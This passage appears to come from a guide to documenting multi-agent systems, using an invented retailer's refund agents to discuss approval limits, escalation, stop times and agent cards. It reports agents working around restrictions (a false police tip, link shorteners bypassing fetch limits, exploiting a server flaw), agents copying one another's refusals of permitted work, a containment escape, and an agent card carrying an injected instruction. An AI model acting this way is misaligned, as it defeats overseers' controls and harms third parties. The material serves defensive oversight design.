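
Model collapse requires a new generation of models. The nearest equivalent would be Coordinator summarizing earlier summaries and losing unusual details each time, so the card requires it to work from the original record. Subliminal learning and the mixture effect also came from changes to a model's weights, and these experiments give no reason to expect the same effect from a summary in a prompt. The screening result applies in part, because a filter can pass harmful text that an agent later retrieves. However, the harm comes from what the agent reads in that case, and the instruction-or-data rule limits what such text can make the agent do. All four results would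 apply directly if the retailer used the summaries to tune a model.

Stored text can still influence agents without any training. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported from a stress-testing experiment. One Claude agent wrote in a shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with its task, and declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave. Later agents that shared the notebook also declined. The usual metrics looked normal, and people noticed the refusals only after three days. The notes may not have caused the later refusals, since agents on similar models might have declined anyway. But staff would have known where to look if a card had listed the notebook as shared memory, along with its writers and readers.

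### Errors in 10,000 summaries

For the refund system, factual errors are a more immediate problem than hidden traits. Coordinator writes 10,000 case summaries a month, and a person checks 500 of them. In each new case, Evidence reads five summaries of recent cases from the same courier depot to see whether parcels have been going missing there. Suppose 2% of summaries are wrong, for example because they state that the depot lost a parcel when the customer had only claimed it did.

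The chance that one summary is correct is 0.98. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6%. That is about 960 cases a month, although many of the errors would not change the decision.

The 2% error rate is an estimate. If a random check of 500 summaries found ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 1.1% to 3.6%. The share of cases that encounter an error could then range from about 5% to 17%. The card should give this range along with the number of summaries checked.

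Checking 500 summaries measures the error rate but barely reduces it. If the reviewer corrects all ten errors, about 190 remain, and the share of affected cases falls only from 9.6% to 9.1%.

The calculation also fails if the errors are related. For example, a broken scanner at the depot could make Claims report delivered parcels as lost, and all five summaries may then repeat the mistake. In the extreme case where the five are always right or wrong together, only 2% of cases involve an error, but in those cases Evidence finds five summaries that agree. It could easily mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

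### What provenance labels change

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from and what others may do with it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend recording the times, the people or software involved, and each processing step, and using hashes to reveal later changes. The label below is for one of the retailer's summaries.

| Label field | Entry (invented) | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
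| Writer | Coordinator; Model M, release of 3 November 2026 | Staff can find every summary from a faulty release |
| Sources | Case 48213: customer's message, reply from Claims | Evidence can open the originals; deleting the case also deletes the summary |
| Basis for "lost" | Customer's statement only | The claim does not turn into a finding |
| Human check | None | Evidence treats the summary as a lead |
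| Permitted and barred uses | Comparison with later cases; no training | Software leaves the summary out of training sets |

The label doesn't make summaries more accurate, so 9.6% of cases would still involve an error. It is useful only with a rule for handling unchecked text. Without one, Evidence might rely on five unchecked summaries to report that the depot keeps losing parcels. The retailer's rule is that Evidence must confirm an unchecked summary in the original case record before relying on it. This would reveal that one summary presented a customer's claim as fact. The sources field would also show that several summaries rest on reports from the same scanner, but Evidence would need other information to discover that the scanner was broken.

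Opening every original would largely defeat the purpose of summaries. Evidence reads five summaries for each case, or 50,000 a month, and about 47,500 of those readings would be of unchecked summaries. The retailer could instead require Evidence to open the originals only when the summaries would change the finding. If that happened in one case in twenty, Evidence would open about 2,400 originals a month.

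This rule works only if the label is in the text that Evidence reads. If the label were in a separate file, the agent couldn't tell that nobody had checked the summary. Labels for training data, however, need to be in a separate file, so if the retailer ever lifts its ban on training with the summaries, it should first move their labels out of the text.

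## Deciding which actions need a person and how they are escalated

Many entries in the refund card end with an employee deciding what to do about a large refund, two conflicting delivery dates, or a warning from another agent. Each decision takes several minutes, and a reviewer with too many may start approving actions without reading the details. The card therefore has to reserve human review for high-risk actions, which are those that are hard to reverse, are costly, or affect someone's rights or safety. It also has to state how an agent escalates such an action, which means stopping and passing the decision to a named person or team.

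### Grading an action

Four outcomes are enough for most systems. "Allow" means the agent acts and the trace records it. "Allow and report" also puts the action on a list that a person reads afterwards. "Ask first" makes the agent wait for approval. "Forbid" means the software blocks the action, whoever requests it, although an employee may still take the same action without the agents.

Whether an action needs approval has to depend on both its reversibility and the size of the possible loss. A rule based only on irreversibility would make every €5 refund wait for an employee, while one based only on size would require approval for a €900 draft that anyone could delete. The invented retailer therefore starts with the worst loss that would remain after staff tried to undo the action. It allows the action if no loss would remain, allows and reports it if the loss would be at most €100, requires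 approval first if the loss would be at most €1,000, and forbids it if the loss would be larger.

Two further questions can raise an outcome to "ask first" but never lower it. One is whether the action seriously affects people who can't easily undo it themselves. The other is whether evidence is missing or contradictory.

| Action (invented) | Loss nobody can recover | Other considerations | Outcome |
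|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None | None | Allow |
| Send a courier query | Small; order data leaves the company | None | Allow and report |
| Refund €60 | €60 | Evidence agrees | Allow and report |
| Refund €60 | €60 | Claims reports a signature, the customer denies it | Ask first |
| Refund €180 | €180 | Evidence agrees | Ask first |
| Refuse a refund | None to the retailer, which can still pay later | The customer is out of pocket and may ask for a person | Allow and report |
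| Bar a customer from further refunds | Hard to estimate | Affects every later claim | Ask first |
| Refund €1,400 | €1,400 | None | Forbid |

The retailer also reports refusals, which are easy to leave off such a list because no money moves. If a system asks for approval only before paying, no one will notice when it wrongly refuses a customer.

Anthropic graded harm in a similar way when it examined real sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Its scale, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), runs from 0 for a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A separate scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. The retailer should also keep the two scores separate, because a €900 refund is no less risky when the customer has clearly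 asked for it.

Irreversible actions are rare in most agents' work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. The refund system is unusual because nearly every successful case ends in a payment that nobody can reverse.

### Small actions that add up

Checking actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over many of them. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that such checks are no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because the checks don't show where the whole series of actions is leading.

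Suppose a customer claims €95 on each of twelve orders within 90 days. Every refund is automatic, yet together they come to €1,140, more than the agents may pay on one order even with approval. The retailer can instead grade each refund by

*S* + *a*,

where *a* is the new refund and *S* is the total of automatic refunds to that customer in the previous 90 days, whichever agent prepared them. With a limit of €300, the fourth €95 claim would wait for an employee. An honest customer who has had bad luck loses some time but not the money.

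Lenient decisions can accumulate too, and they are harder to add up than amounts of money. For example, Intake accepts a claim two days after the deadline, Evidence accepts a photograph because Claims has not answered, and Payments then refunds €90. Each agent stays within its own limits, but the refund goes out on a late claim with no delivery check. The retailer has its agents enter every exception in the case record, and its software sends any case with two exceptions to a person.

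Software outside the agents should keep these counts, because each agent has access only to its own step. The retailer also counts refunds per depot, because a total per customer would miss a broken scanner that makes one depot report delivered parcels as lost.

### How people handle approval requests

Sending an action to a person helps only if the person examines it. The largest recent test suggests that people often don't. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

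Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and Anthropic was comparing human review with a product it sells. An employee whose whole job is to check refunds will probably do better than a programmer interrupted mid-task. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's security results. Willison also noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the harmful actions.

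Records of ordinary Claude Code use fit the pattern, as users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate is partly justified because most prompts concern routine commands. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands. This is a reason for the retailer to ask a person for one decision about a whole case rather than a separate approval for each step.

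Many users also stop the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" choices only widen what an agent may do, because no product they examined offers a principled way to narrow it again. The retailer could give each standing permission an end date.

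The February study of autonomy gives more reason to think that people can oversee agents without approving each action. Newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

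That method suits programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. An employee watching refunds go out can only stop the next one. The figures also come from one company's product, and more interruptions do not prove that users interrupted at the right moments.

### The reviewer's hours

The approval limit determines how long a reviewer can spend on each case. Suppose a proper review takes six minutes and the retailer has one reviewer with 120 hours a month.

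| Approval needed above (invented) | Cases a month | Hours needed at 6 minutes each | Minutes available per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 800 | 80 | 9 |
| €50 | 3,000 | 300 | 2.4 |

The lower limit sends more refunds to a person, but reviewing them all takes two and a half reviewers. A single reviewer who spent six minutes on each case would finish 1,200 a month and leave 1,800 waiting. If the reviewer rushed to finish all 3,000, the larger refunds would also get less attention.

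Rushing reviewers could cost more than the extra reviews save. Suppose the 800 larger refunds average €250, the 2,200 additional ones average €75, and 3% of the money in each group would be paid out in error without review. Suppose also that a reviewer with enough time catches 80% of the errors and a rushed one catches 30%.

| Approach (invented) | Prevented above €100 | Prevented from €50 to €100 | Total |
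|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of €100, full reviews | €4,800 | €0 | €4,800 |
| Limit of €50, rushed reviews | €1,800 | €1,485 | €3,285 |

Hiring more reviewers would keep the quality up, but the 2,200 additional cases would take 220 hours a month. At €30 an hour, that costs €6,600, or 4% of the €165,000 at stake. Only 3% of that money is paid out wrongly, so the reviews would cost more than they could save.

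The retailer keeps the €100 limit and checks one in twenty of the refunds from €50 to €100 after payment, which takes 11 hours a month. The reviewer also checks another 150 smaller cases because of conflicting evidence or running totals, which takes 15 hours. Larger refunds take 80 hours, so the total is 106 hours, leaving 14 for busy weeks.

The catch rates in this example are guesses, but the retailer can measure its own by planting bad requests, as the coding study did. Software must block payment on the planted requests. If a reviewer caught 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 89%, so the retailer should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

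### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed rule compares a recorded value with a limit, such as a refund amount with €100. It works the same way after 50 cases as it did on the first, but it can't assess whether a customer's story makes sense. A model can try to assess that, but it may be wrong or be tricked.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes combining "hard" and "soft" controls. Breaking a hard rule always leads to a block or an escalation. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which the software can weigh with the context before it allows or escalates the action. These controls are part of the framework's trustworthiness pillar, which depends on limits and human oversight. The other two pillars are transparency (records of what an agent did) and accountability (the ability to trace each decision to its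 source).

In their examples, a payment above a set amount triggers a hard rule, while trading in volatile shares triggers a soft one. Destructive commands go through a fixed check, and a language model then assesses the result. Each rule is a small structured record, similar to those in a Policy Card, that names the tool, the type of control and what happens next.

The examples also show how easily forbidding an action can be confused with requiring approval for it. A table of sample rules blocks agents from reading credential files, but the sample code sends requests to read the same kind of file to a person for approval. A card has to specify which rule applies. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

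How accurately models judge actions varies with the task. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an earlier version of the classifier let through 115 of 142 actions that were broader than the user had authorised (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Overly broad actions are harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command.

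Wang and colleagues give two reasons why better models may not remove the problem. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the judge in the same way. And some decisions depend on facts that nobody gave the model, such as a promise a manager made to a customer by phone.

None of the 21 products surveyed in April 2026 relied on a language model alone to decide what was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer for several Claude Code plans, but it kept other limits. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can also define "hard denies", which the classifier should not approve even if someone asks. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

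The retailer uses fixed rules to set the minimum level of review, and a model can only raise that level. A €180 refund still waits for an employee even if a fraudster fools the model. The model can also send a €70 refund to the reviewer if it detects that the customer's photograph shows a different coat.

False alarms limit how far the retailer can rely on the model to escalate cases. About 9,200 cases a month fall below the approval limit. At the 1.84% rate of unnecessary escalations in Pan and Hou's 85-tool system, the model would wrongly send about 170 of them to the reviewer. Checking those would take 17 hours, slightly more than the reviewer has left. At the stress test's rate of 20%, the model would wrongly send over 1,800, which would take more than 180 hours. The retailer should measure the model's false-alarm rate on past cases before letting it escalate live ones.

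Cheng and colleagues would reduce human oversight as an agent proves reliable, but they do not specify how much proof is enough. One possible standard is for staff to carefully check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no errors, which would let them be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A run of 300 approvals would not meet this standard, because a reviewer who clicked without reading would produce the same record.

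### The escalation entry

Each action graded "ask first" and each fault that should stop an agent needs an escalation entry. Here are two entries for the refund system.

| Field | Refund needing approval (invented) | Possible double payments (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order's refunds would pass €100, the customer's running total would pass €300, or evidence conflicts | Two payment numbers for one refund, or none after ten minutes |
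| Agent that stops | Payments, on this case only | Payments, on all cases |
| Person notified | The reviewer on duty, through the approval system | The duty manager, by phone |
| Evidence shown | Amount, order record, customer's own words, reply from Claims, earlier refunds, anything missing | Affected cases, each refund call and its result |
| Time limit | Eight working hours | 15 minutes |
| Default if nobody answers | No payment; the case goes to the deputy and Intake tells the customer about the delay | Payments stays stopped; the deputy gets a call |
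| Deputy | A second trained reviewer | The deputy head of refunds |
| Power to halt other agents | None | The duty manager may stop all four agents |
| Restart conditions | A valid approval number; a new request if the amount or evidence changes | Staff have checked every refund without a payment number, and the duty manager has recorded the cause |

The time limit, the default and the deputy are easy to forget because they matter only when something else has gone wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' example of an email agent, the human approval settings cover who decides what, when and through which channel, but include none of these three fields.

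If nobody responds to an escalation, the system should default to its safest state, which doesn't always mean stopping every agent. Holding a refund is safe for the retailer and tolerable for the customer if somebody decides soon. Stopping Intake as well would leave customers writing to an agent that never answers, so the duty manager would first have to redirect their messages to staff.

Deputies need enough time to cover for an absent reviewer. Over 20 working days, 800 cases come to 40 a day, or four hours of work. If the deputy can spare only one hour, 30 cases will be left waiting after the first day of the reviewer's absence.

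A reviewer who sees only Coordinator's summary can't tell whether it is wrong. The evidence field therefore has to show the customer's own words and the reply from Claims, both taken directly from the records, with any conflict between them at the top.

### What happens after a refusal

An agent that meets a restriction may look for another way to finish the task. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around its fetch tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

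Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip while following instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

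Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company took over two months to discover the incident, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic has since changed its training to reduce such behaviour and, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

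The card needs a field that records whether an action was blocked by a refusal or a technical failure. After a lost connection, Payments may check the result and try again. After a refusal, it must not try to achieve the same outcome another way, such as by asking Coordinator to open a second case for the rest of the money. The software should recognise such attempts and block them.

How much an agent may do after one of its actions is blocked depends on the stakes. In auto mode, Claude usually looks for a safer approach, which is useful when the task is harmless and only the method was risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response to models that try to escape a test environment. A classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The retailer uses this stricter response for refunds.

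A model's provider can also interrupt an agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. When the service flags actions, someone should review them, but a flag does not mean that anyone broke a rule. The service can also miss problems or flag legitimate work. OpenAI notes that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping, so a card should record the two settings separately.

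Another field records who notifies people outside the organisation and how soon after discovery, subject to any shorter legal deadline. It should also record how staff would discover the event, because a promise to notify people within 24 hours of discovery does little to help them if nobody notices the event for two months. At the retailer, software checks each night that every courier query matches an open refund case and reports any that don't.

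### Measuring how long a stop takes

An entry saying that a system can be switched off is weak unless someone has timed the shutdown. For example, OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs using models across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

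If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This protects against a stop mechanism that fails unnoticed. OpenAI had reason to want that protection because an automatic stop had failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. However, a fault in Control Room can also halt legitimate work, which a research laboratory may tolerate more easily than a hospital.

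The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or a monitoring system, decides to intervene. The full time during which an agent can do harm is

*T* = *T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>halt</sub>.

The false police tip took over two months to detect, so a faster halt would have made no difference. Stopping a model's output also does not stop a payment that a tool is already processing. The retailer therefore measures the time until the refund tool refuses a call, and records the times for detection and decision separately.

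| Additional field | Entry for Payments (invented) |
|---|---|
| Blocked actions | After a refusal, Payments ends the attempt and alerts the duty manager; a second attempt at the same refund stops the agent |
| Outside notification | The head of refunds contacts affected customers and the courier company within 24 hours of discovery; the record includes the dates of the event, discovery and notice |
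| Measured stop time | Test on 1 December 2026: nine minutes to detect planted double payments, three to decide, 20 seconds until the refund tool refused a call; repeat every three months and after any change to the tool |

Twelve minutes is acceptable at the normal pace of about one request every four minutes. But if a fault made Payments issue a €100 refund every second, the agent would reach its daily limit of €20,000 in 200 seconds, long before the duty manager decided. The retailer could add a fixed rule that disables the agent's login at the eleventh payment within a minute. With the measured 20-second delay, about 31 payments would go out, a loss of about €3,100.

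## Documenting systems that cross organisations

The retailer can disable its Payments agent within seconds, but it cannot disable the Claims agent, which belongs to the courier company. An ecosystem sheet records what the two companies have agreed about the parts of the system that only one of them controls. The authority they share determines how much they can agree on and check.

### Three tiers of governance

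In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute distinguish three tiers by the minimum rules that two interacting agents share.

| Tier | What a deployer can know | What it can record | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | How it set up each agent, and who owns it | A complete trace | Permissions, limits and shutdown for every agent |
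| Several organisations share agreed rules | Its own agents, plus whatever the agreement makes the others disclose | Its own part of the trace, which it can join to the others' if they use shared identifiers | Controls on its own agents; for the rest, contract terms and checks in shared software |
| Open environment with no central authority | Its own agents; perhaps not who runs the other agent, or whether a person is replying | The messages it sent and received | Limits on its own agents, including a refusal to deal |

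One system can have links in all three tiers. The retailer's four agents are in the first tier and the courier query is in the second. A customer's software agent belongs in the second tier if the customer has logged in, has accepted the retailer's terms and can be trusted to follow them. Otherwise, it belongs in the third. The language model's provider does not add a tier, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model provider as jointly deploying one agent. But two departments of the same company may need an ecosystem sheet if neither governs the other.

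A company can lose track of agents even in the first tier. If someone shuts down a lead agent but not its helpers, the helpers keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass the shutdown signal to the helpers it started, and that every helper have a time limit in case the signal fails.

In the second tier, a company can no longer reverse a mistake by itself. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer whose agent negotiates for server hardware over several days. The buyer sets a spending limit of $20,000, then realises it should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's main recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and by then the supplier may have shipped the goods. A final check of the limit would have prevented the deal, and a cooling-off period would have given the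 buyer time to cancel it.

Each company also logs only its own agents, so no single company's records cover the whole system. Reid and colleagues propose shared identifiers, a log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each company on the record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the company to that account but does not prove that the actions happened. They also recommend that participants agree on an incident plan in advance, report incidents to one another and test their agents together. Testing against an imitation of another company's agent gives weaker evidence, because the imitation relies on guesses about how that agent works.

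In an open environment, an agent's identity is uncertain because no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reputation scores are a poor substitute, since one agent can register under many names and recommend itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Because of this uncertainty, and because no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A company can give its own agent a narrow task and few tools, as the retailer does with Intake, or rely on voluntary identity standards. The standards are mature, but they depend on public infrastructure that is not yet mature.

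### The A2A agent card, field by field

The courier company publishes an A2A agent card for Claims at a fixed address on its web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 agent card fields in version 1.0 of the protocol, eight of them required.

| Field | Required | What it contains | Entry for Claims (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | A name people can read | Claims |
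| Description | Yes | What the agent is for | Answers questions about parcels |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Addresses for requests, in order of preference, each with a protocol version | One address, version 1.0 |
| Version | Yes | The agent's version | 3.2 |
| Capabilities | Yes | Optional features, such as sending a reply in pieces | A fuller card after login |
| Default input modes | Yes | Formats the agent accepts | Structured data |
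| Default output modes | Yes | Formats the agent returns | Structured data |
| Skills | Yes | Tasks on offer, each with an identifier, name, description and tags | Delivery status |
| Provider | No | The organisation behind the agent | The courier company |
| Documentation address | No | Link to instructions | The courier's developer pages |
| Security schemes | No | Ways to log in | Account key |
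| Security requirements | No | The login a caller must use | Account key |
| Signatures | No | Codes for checking the card's publisher and text | One signature |
| Icon address | No | Link to a picture | None |

According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a client uses the first listed interface that it supports, and the call fails if it supports none. The client must also include the protocol version in every request, because an agent that receives no version number assumes the older version 0.3.

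Google Cloud describes a skill as something the agent is highly likely to do successfully. But providers write their own agents' skill descriptions, and *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, finds no mechanism in it for verifying them.

The Agent Card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has no field for the underlying model, a responsible person, data retention or liability. This is partly deliberate, because the protocol is meant to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The card does have a version field, but a provider could replace the model without changing the version number.

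### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the card's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if someone has altered the card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, warns that someone who tampers with a card could redirect requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks.

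Signing is optional, and an unsigned card still conforms to the specification (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). In AG2, developers switch on signing and checking separately, and a signature gives no protection if the client never checks it. The client also needs a trustworthy source for the public key. If it accepted any key the card pointed to, an attacker could replace the card, the signature and the key together. The retailer should get the key directly from the courier company and store it in advance.

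A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claims are true or that the agent is safe. If the courier company signs a card promising accurate delivery dates, the signature stays valid even when every date is wrong. An intruder who steals the signing key can also produce valid signatures.

The text of a card can be an attack, because a client's language model may read it when choosing an agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million web domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently classified the text of each card, agreed on 300, and settled the other 10 by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency service, included an instruction for agents to make that service their top recommendation. The small number of public cards suggests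 that companies seldom use them to find unknown agents, although the search could not count cards that companies exchange privately.

The researchers then tested nine language models as screeners. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and 14 of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged almost half of the benign cards. Detection rates on 260 deceptive cards written for the study ranged from about 26% to 92% across models. A company that screens cards automatically should therefore record which model it uses and how often that model raises false alarms.

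The researchers examined only the contents of the cards. They did not run the advertised agents, so a card they classed as benign could belong to an agent that behaves badly. They also did not measure how often the deceptive cards would fool a working client. The retailer avoids much of the risk because its staff chose Claims themselves and its software treats the card as data, never as an instruction.

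### Registries and discovery

A client needs a provider's address before it can fetch a card, so someone looking for a new agent may start with a registry, a searchable list of agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the registry of Agentverse, a platform for running agents, had more than 36,000 entries in early 2026. The registry lists each agent's address, protocols and abilities. Dey and Viradecha consider it an open question whether an agent created on Agentverse could prove its identity or reputation on another company's platform.

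Registries can also update information that would go out of date in a saved copy of a card. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a registry whose entries include certificates, an expiry date and a trust level. Its search service leaves out agents whose registration has expired or been revoked.

Other proposals would have someone verify what an agent can do. *TessIndex* (2026) would attach tamper-resistant receipts to verified abilities, while *AgentDID* (2026) would have qualified outside bodies check claims about an agent and sign the ones they confirm. *AgentDID*'s sample credential gives an agent's score on a general test of planning and tool use. That score would be weak evidence that Claims reads delivery records correctly, and it could be wrong once the agent's model changes. The verifier's independence also matters. Under *Agent Identity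 URI Scheme* (2026), the organisation that vouches for an agent may be the one that runs it.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft standard, would let separate search services for AI tools and agents work together. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) explains that most language models choose tools from descriptions in their prompts, an approach that becomes impractical with thousands of tools. Under ARD, publishers describe each tool or agent once, on their own domain, and a search service outside the model finds suitable ones. The service can also use the publisher's identity, compliance information and past usage. The August version, 0.91, is still a proposal.

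ARD could help the retailer find a second courier's agent, but the two companies would still need an agreement on how long the courier may keep customers' postcodes and who pays for a false delivery report.

### The sheet for the retailer and the courier

| Part of the sheet | What it records | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and contacts | The companies, their agents and who answers for them | Retailer: Evidence, head of refunds. Courier: Claims, head of delivery data. Both have a duty phone |
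| Permitted requests | What each agent may ask, and what the answers mean | Evidence may request a delivery status, up to 500 times a day. "Delivered" means handed over at the address; "held" means waiting at a pickup point |
| Identity checks | How each side proves who it is | Evidence uses the retailer's courier account; the retailer checks the Claims card with a key it received in person |
| Data terms | What crosses the boundary, and what the receiver may do with it | Parcel number and postcode; deletion after 90 days; no model training |
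| Notice of changes | Which changes need a warning, and how early | 14 days for a new model, new instructions or a new meaning for a status; same day for urgent security repairs |
| Shared suppliers | Services on which both sides depend | One cloud company; different language models |
| Stops and incidents | Who may stop the connection, and what happens next | Either side may stop at once; each reports incidents within 24 hours of discovery and keeps its logs |
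| Liability | Who pays for which losses | The courier pays for losses caused by an unannounced change; the retailer pays for its own errors |
| Facts no participant can see | Gaps that neither side's records can fill | Whether one customer makes similar claims at several retailers |

The sheet should define each message field. Reid and colleagues point out that fields such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations even if every message has the correct format. Each agent then acts on its own interpretation, and neither reports an error.

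The last row stops each company from assuming that the other is watching. Each retailer knows only its own refund claims, and the courier company receives queries from many retailers but does not know who received a refund. A dishonest customer could therefore make a modest claim at each of ten shops without looking suspicious to any of them. Companies can sometimes close such a gap without pooling customer records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

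Shared suppliers create two kinds of risk. If the cloud company fails, Evidence and Claims may both stop, and neither can cover for the other. If the two agents use the same language model, their agreement on an answer is less reason to trust it. Shared models are likely, since the AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, found heavy reliance on three model families. But a company may not learn which model its partner uses unless their contract requires the partner to disclose it.

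Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

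### A model change without notice

Suppose the courier company replaces the model behind Claims with Model M, which the retailer's agents also use, and tells nobody. The old model reported a parcel at a pickup point as "held", but Model M reports it as "delivered".

The retailer's document checks do not detect the change. The agent card has no field for the model, so its text is unchanged and its signature is still valid. The replies still have the right format, with a parcel number, a status and a date. The hash of the courier query is also the same, because the retailer's own team wrote that tool.

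Suppose 3% of refund requests, or about ten a day, concern parcels at pickup points. Until Monday, Intake told these customers where to collect their parcels. Now Claims reports a delivery that the customer denies, and because the two accounts conflict, each case goes to the employee who reviews refunds. At six minutes each, the 300 extra cases take 30 hours a month, but the reviewer has only 14 to spare. The reviewer runs out of time in about two weeks, while customers wait for a decision on parcels they could have collected.

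The retailer can find the problem sooner by counting each status. It receives about 333 requests a day. If cases are independent, the chance that an ordinary day has no "held" parcels at all is

0.97³³³ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 25,000. One day without any is therefore a strong warning. The number of "delivered" replies would be a poorer signal, since ten more of them could easily be ordinary variation. The companies could also query a few test parcels every night whose true status they both know, including one at a pickup point. This would show what had changed as well as that something had.

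On Tuesday the duty manager stops the courier query and phones the courier's contact. The courier company keeps Model M but corrects its instructions, and the retailer repeats the parcel tests before it reconnects. The retailer cannot inspect Claims, so these tests are its main evidence that the repair worked. Staff then use the source labels on stored case summaries to find and correct any that relied on Monday's replies.

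The sheet needs a new entry under shared suppliers, because both companies now depend on Model M. The liability entry covers about ten unnecessary reviews, which amount to an hour's work. The opposite error could have cost much more. If the new model had reported the held parcels as lost, Claims would have agreed with the customers, and many refunds would have gone out automatically, with no conflict to alert the reviewer. Ten wrong refunds a day at €60 each would come to €600 a day.

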